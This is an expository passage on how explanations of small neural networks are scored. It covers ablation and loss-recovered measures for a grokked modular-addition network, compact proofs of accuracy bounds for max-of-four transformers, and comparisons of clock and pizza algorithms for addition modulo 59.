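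Unlike the ablations described earlier, this one alters the logits after the network has run, and the altered logits for one pair depend on the original logits for all the others. It therefore tests which patterns in the outputs matter, but it cannot show where the network computes them. To test that, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values from the fitted formulas. In another test, they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output weights use.

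### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablation of the logits into two measures they could track during training. One, restricted loss, is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the constant and the 20 patterns that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the general method alone.

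Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. The network could have worked out the answers to these pairs or memorised them. Memorised answers should spread thinly over thousands of patterns, so deleting a few would raise the loss only slightly, whereas the general method depends entirely on the key frequencies. The coefficients still come from the full table, so excluded loss depends partly on logits for pairs outside the training set.

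These measures showed changes that training and test loss did not. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell with training loss, as it should if the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed nearly flat, so the network built most of the general method while it still failed on new pairs. Test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

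Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the analysis on what appears to be the same network, since it has the same five key frequencies and the same number of neurons tied to them. He calculated a version of restricted loss over all 12,769 pairs and over the training pairs alone, and the two curves were identical throughout training. If the key frequencies had also helped with memorising, the loss should have been lower on the training pairs.

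### Scores that all round to 100%

The table gives the main results for the finished network. The baseline for loss recovered is a uniform guess over the 113 possible answers, which has a loss of ln 113 = 4.727.

| Change to the network | Loss | Multiple of original loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 100.0000% |
| 433 neurons replaced by fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.03 | 100.0000% |
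| Neurons limited to waves of a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.23 | 100.0000% |
| Only key frequencies kept in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 | 100.0000% |
| Only the ten readout directions kept | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.49 | 100.0000% |
| Logits replaced by five cosine terms | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.20 | 100.0000% |
| Route that bypasses the neurons set to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 | 100.0000% |
| Ten readout directions removed | 5.27 | 22 million | −11.5% |

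The percentage of loss recovered separates only the last row from the others. Keeping only the key frequencies recovers 100.0000036% of the loss, and cutting the route around the neurons recovers 99.9999858%. Even a loss of exactly zero would score only 100.0000051%, and the loss could rise almost tenfold before the fourth decimal place changed. For a network this accurate, the ratio of the losses is much more informative.

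Cutting the route around the neurons nearly quadrupled the loss, but Nanda and colleagues treated the route as unimportant because the starting loss was so small. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the answers are correct, since accuracy did not change.

For every row except the last, the average loss is low enough to prove that accuracy is perfect. If the network gives a wrong answer, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With the route cut, the total loss over all 8,939 test pairs is about 0.008, so none of the answers can be wrong. A low average over a sample of pairs could not rule out errors on the other pairs.

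Balcells ran the network on all 12,769 pairs and found an average loss of 2.016 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 0.0026, so the network adds every pair correctly. The average is lower than on the test pairs. If both averages come from the same network, its average loss on the training pairs must be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, less than half that on the test pairs. That would mean the network is still more confident about the pairs it trained on, long after it learned the general method.

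Losses this small are also subject to rounding error, even when every pair is run. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, the numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The usual calculation of the loss passes through numbers in this range, so the loss on a single pair can come out as zero or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, but nothing in between. Balcells used a higher-precision calculation for this network. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that rounding errors in converting logits to probabilities can have a larger effect, preventing grokking altogether in networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint.

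### Removing one frequency at a time

Nanda and colleagues also deleted the key frequencies from the logits one by one. The loss rose significantly each time, which they took as confirmation that all five are necessary. Balcells ran a similar test, removing the group of neurons tied to each frequency, and concluded that the network could lose any one of these groups without catastrophic harm. Balcells' figures, which cover all 12,769 pairs, support both descriptions. The last column gives the largest number of pairs the altered network could be getting wrong, calculated using the ln 2 argument.

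| Frequency removed | Loss | Multiple of original loss | Loss recovered | Most pairs that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.00020 | 990 | 99.996% | 3 |
| 35 | 0.00046 | 2,280 | 99.990% | 8 |
| 41 | 0.0019 | 9,510 | 99.959% | 35 |
| 42 | 0.0052 | 25,800 | 99.890% | 95 |
| 52 | 0.0244 | 121,000 | 99.484% | 449 |

Every frequency looks dispensable by loss recovered but not by the ratio, since removing even the least important one makes the loss about a thousand times worse. The remaining four cosines still peak at the correct sum, so the correct answer nearly always keeps the largest logit, but its lead over the other answers shrinks. Each frequency therefore adds a lot of confidence but very little accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues removed all ten readout directions together, the network did worse than giving every answer equal probability.

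The explanation is less complete for the 79 neurons that do not fit a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues left these unchanged when they replaced the other 433 with formulas. Balcells found that removing the 79 raised the loss to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times the original. Loss recovered still rounds to 100.0000%, so anyone relying on it would miss the contribution of these neurons, which make up 15% of the total and have no clear explanation.

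### When an ablation improves the network

Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. It also lowered the loss in four more networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds, from 2.05–2.33 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.5–6.2 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the key frequencies instead gave losses of 6.5 to 11, all worse than assigning equal probability to every answer.

Balcells found a much larger improvement with a stricter filter. Nanda and colleagues had kept 40 patterns, eight for each frequency. These included waves of a alone and of b alone that the explanation does not use in the final comparison. Balcells kept only cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the loss over all pairs fell by a factor of about 190, from 2.016 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹.

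Balcells interprets the result to mean that the network approximates these waves with small errors, which the filter removes, but adds that the result does not prove this. A rise in the loss would have counted against the explanation. The loss did not rise, so the explanation passed the test.

The improvement in loss shows that the parts of the network outside the explanation are unnecessary for getting the sums right. But it is also evidence that the explanation is not perfectly faithful, meaning that it does not fully match what the network computes. A perfect copy would have the same loss as the network, so an explanation with a lower loss must leave out something the network does, even if only noise.

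The mismatch looks small in the finished network. If the wrong answers all share the remaining probability evenly, multiplying every logit by 1.06 would lower the loss by the same 70% without changing any answers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* describes the same effect during training, where updates to an overfitted network mostly scale up its logits, which lowers the loss without changing the predictions. At this level, a change in loss may reflect little more than a change in confidence.

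Earlier in training, while the network was grokking, its test loss was between 10,000 and 100,000 times as high as the loss with only the key waves kept, according to Balcells. The filtered logits gave far better answers than the network did because the filter had removed the remains of memorisation. The explanation already described the general method inside the network well, but it was badly wrong about the network's outputs on new pairs. A reader who treated a low restricted loss as proof of faithfulness would have predicted correct sums from a network that was still getting many of them wrong.

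Comparing the logits directly avoids this confusion. The five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the main network's logits. Nanda and colleagues repeated this measurement on networks trained on different fractions of the pairs. The key frequencies explained 99.0% of the variance for the network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 63.9% for the one trained on 80%. Both networks had losses below 0.000001 and were more than 99.95% accurate on their test pairs, so loss alone would not have revealed that the explanation fits the second network much worse.

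Nanda and colleagues still count both networks as variants of the same algorithm, and later researchers have largely accepted this view. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani start from the finding that such networks converge on this strategy, and train them up to three times faster by encouraging the embeddings to use few frequencies. However, the four networks from other seeds each used only three or four key frequencies, mostly different from those of the main network, so a researcher has to identify the frequencies and recalculate the scores for each network.

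### A re-test against four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues later applied the step-by-step checks from the previous section to the same explanation. They state the checks as four axioms, two requiring matching features and two requiring unchanged answers. Each requirement is applied once to single steps and once to everything up to a given step.

Where the match was perfect, they reported a failure rate of 0.000335 instead of zero. That is the 95% upper bound that the rule for clean tests gives for about 8,940 inputs:

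1 − 0.05^(1/8,939) ≈ 0.000335

The number of inputs, 8,939, is almost exactly 70% of all pairs, the share outside the training set, so the inputs were probably the test pairs. The bound would allow four failures among the 12,769 pairs, but the rule behind it is meant for a random sample from a larger population, and these 8,939 are all the test pairs. If every one passed, the failure rate on test pairs is exactly zero.

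The only uncertainty left is about the 3,830 training pairs. The test pairs are a poor guide to these, because the network had memorised the training pairs and may still process them slightly differently. Running the training pairs as well would take 43% more computation and replace the bound with an exact failure rate for the whole input space.

The choice of what counts as a match made a far larger difference. When Palumbo and colleagues rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, the failure rate was 1, the worst possible. Tiny errors can cause this if the rounded values have to agree exactly. For example, 0.449 and 0.451 differ by only 0.002, but they round to 0.4 and 0.5. The explanation predicts ten such values for each pair, a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies. If each value independently had a 30% chance of rounding differently, all ten would agree on only about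 3% of pairs. Accepting any two values within a set tolerance, such as 0.05, would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to decide how large the tolerance should be.

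## The largest of four numbers: testing 16.8 million inputs or proving a bound

A computer can run the addition network on all 12,769 pairs almost instantly, so nobody needs a shortcut. Gross and colleagues chose a task where running every input is still possible but takes a lot of computation, and looked for a way to guarantee something about all the inputs with less. They used an explanation of their network to prove an accuracy bound, which is a minimum for the share of all inputs that the network answers correctly. The bound also serves as a score for the explanation, and they could compare it with the exact accuracy.

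### A network that attends and copies

The networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention head, no neurons and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5% of the input space. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all 16,777,216 sequences correctly, or all but about 13,400.

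The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score. It then uses softmax to turn the scores into attention weights, exponentiating each score and dividing the results by their total so that the weights add up to 1. Each number also has a list of 64 contributions, one for each possible answer. The head averages the four lists using the attention weights and adds the result to the logits.

According to the explanation, the head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by 1.236 on average, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence. After exponentiation, this multiplies the number's weight by e^1.236, or about 3.44. In the sequence 12, 25, 40, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. If the last number were 39, the 40's share would fall to 77%.

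The copying shows up in a table with a row for each number and a column for each answer. A number adds about 22 more to its own answer than it adds, on average, to the other answers.

The explanation leaves out a few small effects. A number's position slightly changes its attention and its contributions, and the last number also affects the logits through a direct path around the head. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, mean accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a net gain of very roughly 1,700 sequences per network. More answers than that may have changed, because gains and losses cancel in the average.

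### Exhaustive evaluation as the longest proof

Each proof in the study consists of a computation, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, and an argument that this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The argument is short and applies to every network of this design, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

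The shortest possible proof returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy without looking at the weights. This bound is correct for every network, so it gives no information about any particular one. Exhaustive evaluation is the other extreme. Its argument takes one line because the computation returns the accuracy itself, but the computation takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. On this view, an explanation is useful if it makes the computation much shorter without lowering the bound too far.

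Rounding leaves a small gap in these proofs. The general arguments are about real numbers, but computers run both the network and the bound in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. To close the gap, one would have to prove that rounding changes the bound by at most some small ε and the network's accuracy by at most some small ε′. The guaranteed accuracy would then be the bound minus both. Gross and colleagues expect that existing verification methods can prove these limits, but left that to future work. Exhaustive evaluation avoids the problem if the aim is to score the program exactly as it runs on a particular machine.

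### Worst-case ablation

A computation shorter than exhaustive evaluation has to ignore some of what happens in the network. To prove a bound, it must assume that whatever it ignores takes the values that hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal, or worst-case, ablation.

Let correct(e, u) be 1 if the network's output is correct when its explained parts have the values e and its other parts have the values u, and 0 otherwise. On input x, the actual values are e(x) and u(x).

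- True accuracy is the average over x of correct(e(x), u(x)).
- Resample ablation gives the average over x and x′ of correct(e(x), u(x′)).
- Worst-case ablation gives the average over x of the smallest value of correct(e(x), u) for any possible u.

The actual value u(x) is one of the possibilities considered in the last line, so the worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the true accuracy. Scores from average-case ablations can be above or below the true accuracy.

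Suppose the explained parts always put the correct answer 5 points ahead, and the rest of the network cuts this lead by 6 on one input in 64 and by less than 1 on the others. The true accuracy is 63/64, or 98.4%, and resample ablation gives the same result. Mean ablation gives 100%, because the average cut is about 1. Worst-case ablation gives 0%, because a cut of 6 is possible and the calculation applies it to every input.

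Sorting the inputs into groups and taking the worst value within each group gives a better bound. If the calculation could separate the one input in 64 from the others, it would recover the 98.4%. More groups usually give a higher bound but also a longer proof. The explanation helps in choosing groups whose members behave alike.

### A proof from sequences with few different numbers

The most successful shortcut uses what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, 12, 12, 40, 38 and 25, 25, 40, 38 are pure, while 12, 25, 40, 38 is mixed. If the model answers both pure sequences correctly, whatever the order of their first three numbers, it must also answer the mixed one correctly.

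The reason lies in how softmax averages. Choose one wrong answer, and let a number's "push" be how far it moves that answer ahead of the correct one. The head's total effect is the sum of attention × push divided by the sum of attention, using the exponentiated scores as the attention. Suppose that the 40 and the 38 together have an attention of 100 and an attention × push of −2,000. Each 12 adds 10 and 400 to these sums, and each 25 adds 30 and 300. (These figures are made up for easy arithmetic.)

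| The other two numbers | Sum of attention × push | Sum of attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | −1,200 | 120 | −10.00 |
| 25 and 25 | −1,400 | 160 | −8.75 |
| 12 and 25 | −1,300 | 140 | −9.29 |

In the last row, each sum is exactly halfway between the two sums above it. The ratio of two midpoints always lies between the original ratios, so the mixed sequence cannot be worse than the worse of the two pure ones. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. They also considered the simpler fact that a weighted average lies between its extremes. That fact alone gives a bound of 0%, because the worst case puts no attention on the largest number.

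This version of the argument ignores position. In the full proof, Gross and colleagues assume the worst order of the numbers and the most harmful contribution from any position. They keep the last number fixed, so they can calculate the direct path exactly.

The algorithm goes through every combination of the largest number, the last number, and the number of other positions that hold something smaller than the largest. For each, it counts how many smaller numbers pass the pure test. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 38, and two other positions hold something smaller. If 37 of the 40 smaller numbers pass, the algorithm counts 3 × 37² = 4,107 of the 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences as correct. The other 693 contain at least one failing number, so it counts them as errors even if the network answers them correctly.

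This comes to 178,816 checks, instead of one for each of the 16,777,216 sequences. Each check also takes much less computation, because the computer works out the tables for attention, copying and the direct path only once. The number of operations falls to about 2²⁵, or 34 million. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers. Its average bound is 0.9531, about 4.6 percentage points below the exact accuracy, so the average network answers about 770,000 more sequences correctly than the proof guarantees.

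### Shorter proofs and lower bounds

The cubic proof uses only a small part of the explanation, namely how the network divides into parts and that position has little effect. A subcubic proof can't list every combination of three numbers, so it needs the claim that attention to a number rises steeply with its size.

In one sub-cubic proof, Gross and colleagues set a minimum gap between the largest number and all the smaller ones. They then treat every number at least that far below the largest as if it had the most harmful contributions of any number in that range. This weakens the bound only slightly when the gap is wide enough. In the network they examined most closely, the largest number usually puts the correct answer at least 7 points ahead, while a smaller number can put a wrong answer ahead by about 43 points if it receives all the attention. A number one below the largest receives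 less attention, which reduces the 43 points to about 13, still enough to change the answer. The figure falls to about 1.1 for a number three below the largest and about 0.3 for a number four below.

The gaps needed were typically between 1 and 5. Sequences with numbers inside the gap count as errors, and they make up about 6.9% of the input space for that network. Finding the right gaps by the obvious method takes longer than running the network on every sequence. Gross and colleagues do not count this search in the length of the proof, because checking the gaps once they are found takes little computation.

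They wrote 102 such strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. In the table, each ± is the standard deviation across networks, not sampling error.

| Proof | Accuracy bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging trick | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
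| Simplified attention | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention, cruder error bound | 0.284 ± 0.072 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Attention matrices never multiplied out | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct path | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified direct path, cruder error bound | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The averaging trick doubles the sub-cubic bound. Suppose one term is close to y and another is close to −y, with y between 0 and 63. Their sum is always near zero, but adding their separate worst cases gives 0 + (−63) = −63, because the calculation lets y be 0 in one term and 63 in the other. Moving the average of the first term into the second before taking worst cases removes this problem. The two sub-cubic rows cover the same networks and the same attend-and-copy account, so a low bound can come from loose arithmetic in the proof rather than a bad explanation.

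The bound also depends on how faithful the explanation is to the network. The proofs in the "simplified attention" rows assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. This assumption fits some networks better than others, and the bounds were tighter for networks it fit better. For the strategy with the clearest trend, differences in fit accounted for 41% of the variation in how much of the true accuracy the bound captured.

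The pattern reverses across different strategies, where proofs that use more of the explanation have lower bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use more of the explanation are also shorter, and a shorter proof discards more information about the network. Comparing explanations by their bounds is therefore fair only when the proofs are of similar length.

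### Numbers the network does not copy

The copying claim fails for roughly the numbers 0 to 6, though the exact cut-off varies between networks. These failures hardly matter when a sequence also contains a larger number, because the larger number gets nearly all the attention. A random sample can easily miss the 2,401 sequences that contain no larger number. Gross and colleagues found the exception by reading the copying table, which has only 64 rows.

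The explanation fails in these cases, but the network may still answer correctly. The copying table gives a number's contributions, but the network's answer also depends on the other numbers, their positions and the direct path. If the right answer scores only slightly below a wrong one in the table, these small effects can make it the network's answer. Only running the network on the 2,401 sequences would show which it gets wrong.

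Even if the average network got every sequence with no number above 6 wrong, those sequences would account for less than a fifth of its 13,400 errors. The other 11,000 or so must come from sequences with at least one number above 6, for which copying generally works. Correcting the claim about copying would make the explanation more accurate, but it would leave most of the network's errors unexplained.

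The lowest bound in the table, 0.0000034, guarantees about 57 correct sequences out of 16.8 million. Exactly 57 sequences consist of a single number from 7 to 63 repeated four times. The algorithm handles repeated numbers separately, because dividing attention among four identical numbers doesn't change what the head copies. The guaranteed sequences are therefore probably these 57. If so, the proof showed that copying works but showed nothing about attention.

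### A lookup table with a perfect score

An explanation can overfit even when the score covers every input. Suppose someone offers, as an explanation, a list of all 16.8 million sequences and the network's output for each. The list predicts every output but doesn't explain how the network finds the largest number. When researchers score on a sample, they can expose a list like this by testing inputs it leaves out, but they can't do that when the score already covers every input.

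Less extreme versions are harder to spot. A researcher who sees that the copying claim fails on some sequences could add those sequences as exceptions, run every input again and report a better score. The new score would be exact, but the researcher would have used the same inputs to write the exceptions and to test them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between fitting the data used to build an explanation and fitting data that arrive later. Once researchers have used the whole input space to revise an explanation, only the first kind of fit can be measured on that network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary. They measure this as the log probability an explanation gives the data minus its complexity, and look for explanations that no small edit can improve. Under this rule, adding an exception helps only if the better fit outweighs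 the extra complexity.

Proof length penalises a lookup table in a similar way, since checking the table against the network means running every sequence. Gross and colleagues also measure an explanation's unexplained dimensionality, which is the count of free numbers that remain once the structure it claims is taken as given. Exhaustive evaluation assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, which is 2³⁰ or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, a total of 12,800 numbers.

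That is far fewer than the billion in the lookup table but more than the network's 8,320 weights, so the cubic proof's explanation doesn't compress the network. Only the proofs that simplify attention use clearly fewer free numbers than the network has weights, at about 4,000.

An explanation can be tested on other networks instead of held-out inputs. Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation on one network and then ran the same proof strategies on all 151. The standard deviation of the cubic bound was less than one percentage point, so the bound does not depend on quirks of the first network. A list of that network's outputs would transfer less well, because other networks make different mistakes. But a list of the correct answers would transfer to any accurate network, so this check works only if the explanation's length or number of free parameters is also measured.

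The strategies also transferred to 604 networks trained on longer sequences. For sequences of 20 numbers, exhaustive evaluation would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy across all inputs. Gross and colleagues could only estimate the true accuracy of these networks, at about 99.5%, by sampling inputs.

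The proofs can also cover other weightings of the inputs, because they bound the accuracy separately for each group of sequences. A researcher can, for example, give more weight to sequences of small numbers and recalculate the total. The new bound may be weak if the proof was crude for those sequences.

### Small errors that multiply

Gross and colleagues raise the main objection to their own approach. Parts of a network that look like noise may do almost no harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. In a network with several steps, these allowances multiply.

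They measured the problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). Removing the main pattern from each matrix left a remainder that looked like noise. They then asked how far the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two numbers' scores. Multiplying the remainders together gives the true answer, 1.85, but a shorter proof has to bound it without doing that multiplication.

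The last column of the table below converts each figure into steps. One step is the usual difference in attention score between neighbouring numbers, such as 39 and 40. Singular values measure how much a matrix can stretch a list of numbers.

| Method | Largest possible difference | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some, then bound the differences within rows | 5.67 | 0.8 |
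| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 | about 400 |

An uncertainty of 0.3 steps is harmless, because the proof can still show that 40 gets more attention than 39. With 14 steps, it can no longer show that 40 gets more attention than 30. With 400, it cannot rule out that 0 gets more than 63, and the bound becomes vacuous. The rows all describe the same network and differ only in how much the proof has to assume about how the errors combine.

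In practice, errors tend to cancel. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is usually around 10, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a particular network cancel, beyond the fact that nothing makes them all push in the same direction. Still, the remainders had some structure. When the researchers replaced the entries with random ones of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31, well below the actual 1.85.

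They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and settling for guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, favours this approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out the problems ARC sees in provable guarantees and proposes "heuristic explanations", which are allowed to assume that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. ARC scores such an explanation by adding up, in bits, how surprising its details are and how surprising the network's behaviour remains once those details are known. A lookup table would do badly, because listing the outputs adds about as many bits as it removes.

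ARC also released a draft heuristic explanation, by Gabriel Wu, of the same kind of network that finds the largest number. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, the programme now aims for predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. Such a prediction would be an alternative to a good sample, whereas a proven accuracy bound holds whatever the weights happen to be.

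### Proofs for larger networks

Researchers have since written compact proofs for networks that add modulo 59 and networks that multiply permutations. Later sections cover both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the related aim of finding circuits automatically, with provable guarantees.

Writing a new proof by hand for each network and task is slow, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the key bottleneck. It proposes building the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers of the first as combinations of a few shared features. The proof would follow the error in this description from layer to layer:

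error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in each of four layers, an error at the start could grow 81-fold. This is the compounding problem again, and bounds for a whole language model remain vacuous, but the study obtained non-vacuous bounds for individual layers of neurons in a small model that writes children's stories.

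Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once, because a proof that treats the features separately misses their combined effect. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore penalizes such overlaps when training the crosscoder. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full set of features, compared with 10% without the penalty. These percentages are averages over 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they have sampling error, unlike the bounds.

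## Two accounts of addition modulo 59 compared on every pair

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the middle layer of the modulo-113 network, but not how its neurons turn the first set into the second. This step seems to need multiplication, but a neuron can only add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Researchers have since studied the step in networks that add modulo 59. These networks have 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs, so most of the comparisons below cover every pair.

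### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that some networks avoid the multiplication. It distinguishes two algorithms that both place each number on a circle, as the modulo-113 network does, but with w = 2πk/59 for a key frequency k.

The clock algorithm is the one that Nanda and colleagues described, which multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. At one frequency, its logit for a candidate answer c is

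clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which requires only addition:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in exactly the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because it turns a difference of half a turn into a full turn. Neurons can double an angle approximately without multiplying, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two neurons together can compute an absolute value. The result keeps the length of the midpoint as an extra factor:

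pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas peak at the correct sum, but the pizza peak shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. Take 30 and 3, which add up to 33, at key frequency 12. 30 is at 6/59 of a turn and 3 is at 36/59, so they are almost opposite each other. Apart from full turns, w(a − b) is close to π, and the midpoint is almost at the centre of the circle. The pizza formula's extra factor is 0.027, so this frequency barely separates the correct answer from the others. The pair 46 and 46 also gives 33, but its midpoint is on the circle and the factor is 1. The clock formula gives both pairs the same logits.

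Other frequencies make up for the weak one. For a network with equally weighted key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the factors for inputs 30 and 3 are 0.03, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98. The correct answer still has the largest logit, but it exceeds the next largest by only 0.44, compared with 2.11 for inputs 46 and 46.

Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in a trained network. When they kept only one circle in the network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b. Keeping three circles raised overall accuracy to 91.4%. A network they classed as a clock stayed at 100% with three circles.

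The pizza network gave every position the same fixed attention, while the clock network learned its attention weights and could use them to multiply. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and learned attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the learned share increased.

### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort their networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, uses the gradient of a logit, which lists how much the logit would change if each number in an input's embedding changed slightly. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradient for a and the gradient for b, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings and then uses only their sum, so its gradients should match, while the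 multiplication in the clock algorithm makes them differ. The pizza network scored 0.99 and the clock network 0.33.

This average runs over triples (a, b, c). There are 59³ = 205,379 of them, but Zhong and colleagues used 100 chosen at random to save time, so these scores have sampling error.

Distance irrelevance uses only the correct answer's logit, on all 3,481 pairs:

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread among all pairs

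Spread here means standard deviation. If a network follows the pizza formula exactly, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the measure is 0. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for clock networks.

If a network followed the clock formula exactly, it would give the correct answer the same logit on every pair, and the measure would be zero divided by zero. A high score therefore reflects how a network deviates from the clock formula, even when the measure is computed on every pair.

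### A pizza network with clock logits

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with the fixed attention that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza algorithm. Their main network has 512 neurons, uses the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and adds all 3,481 pairs correctly. They fitted the pizza and clock formulas to its logits and measured R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. The clock formula had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula, even though the clock formula was supposed to describe a different kind of network.

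On its own, 0.86 might pass for a good score with some noise left over. But the two formulas are so similar that the wrong one always does fairly well. If the angles are spread evenly, fitting the pizza formula to perfect clock logits gives

R² = (average of |cos|)² ÷ average of cos² = (2/π)² ÷ ½ ≈ 0.81

and fitting the clock formula to perfect pizza logits gives the same figure. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, also found 0.81 when they tried the wrong formula on artificial logits. An R² of 0.86 is therefore only slightly better than the pizza formula would achieve on a network that did not use the pizza algorithm at all.

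Yip and colleagues traced the mismatch by splitting each neuron's calculation in two. Replacing negative numbers with zero is the same as computing x/2 + |x|/2, so every neuron has a linear half and an absolute-value half. When they recalculated the logits from the absolute-value halves alone, the scores reversed, to 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock. The pizza explanation correctly described the absolute-value half of the layer but omitted the linear half.

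The linear half matters because the neurons respond to more than one frequency. Besides its main frequency, each neuron has a weaker secondary frequency, which is almost always twice the main one. For neurons at frequency 12 it is 24. For those at 22 it is 15, because waves at 44 and 59 − 44 are indistinguishable on whole numbers. The linear half passes on one wave for a and one for b, both with a negative sign, and together they equal a product:

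−cos(w(2a − c)) − cos(w(2b − c)) = −2 cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When the inputs are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term strengthens the correct answer where the pizza formula is weak. It slightly weakens the correct answer when the inputs are close together, but there the answer is already much stronger than it needs to be.

The table shows how strongly one frequency favours the correct answer, with cos(w(a − b)) subtracted at a weight of 0.3 for illustration.

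| Angle between the inputs | Clock | Pizza | Pizza with secondary frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 120° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last column is much flatter than the pizza column, and the clock formula predicts a flat column. At this weight, the clock formula would have an R² of 0.97 and the pizza formula 0.91. The correct answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer rises from 0.44 to 0.91 for the pair 30 and 3, but falls from 2.11 to 1.48 for the pair 46 and 46.

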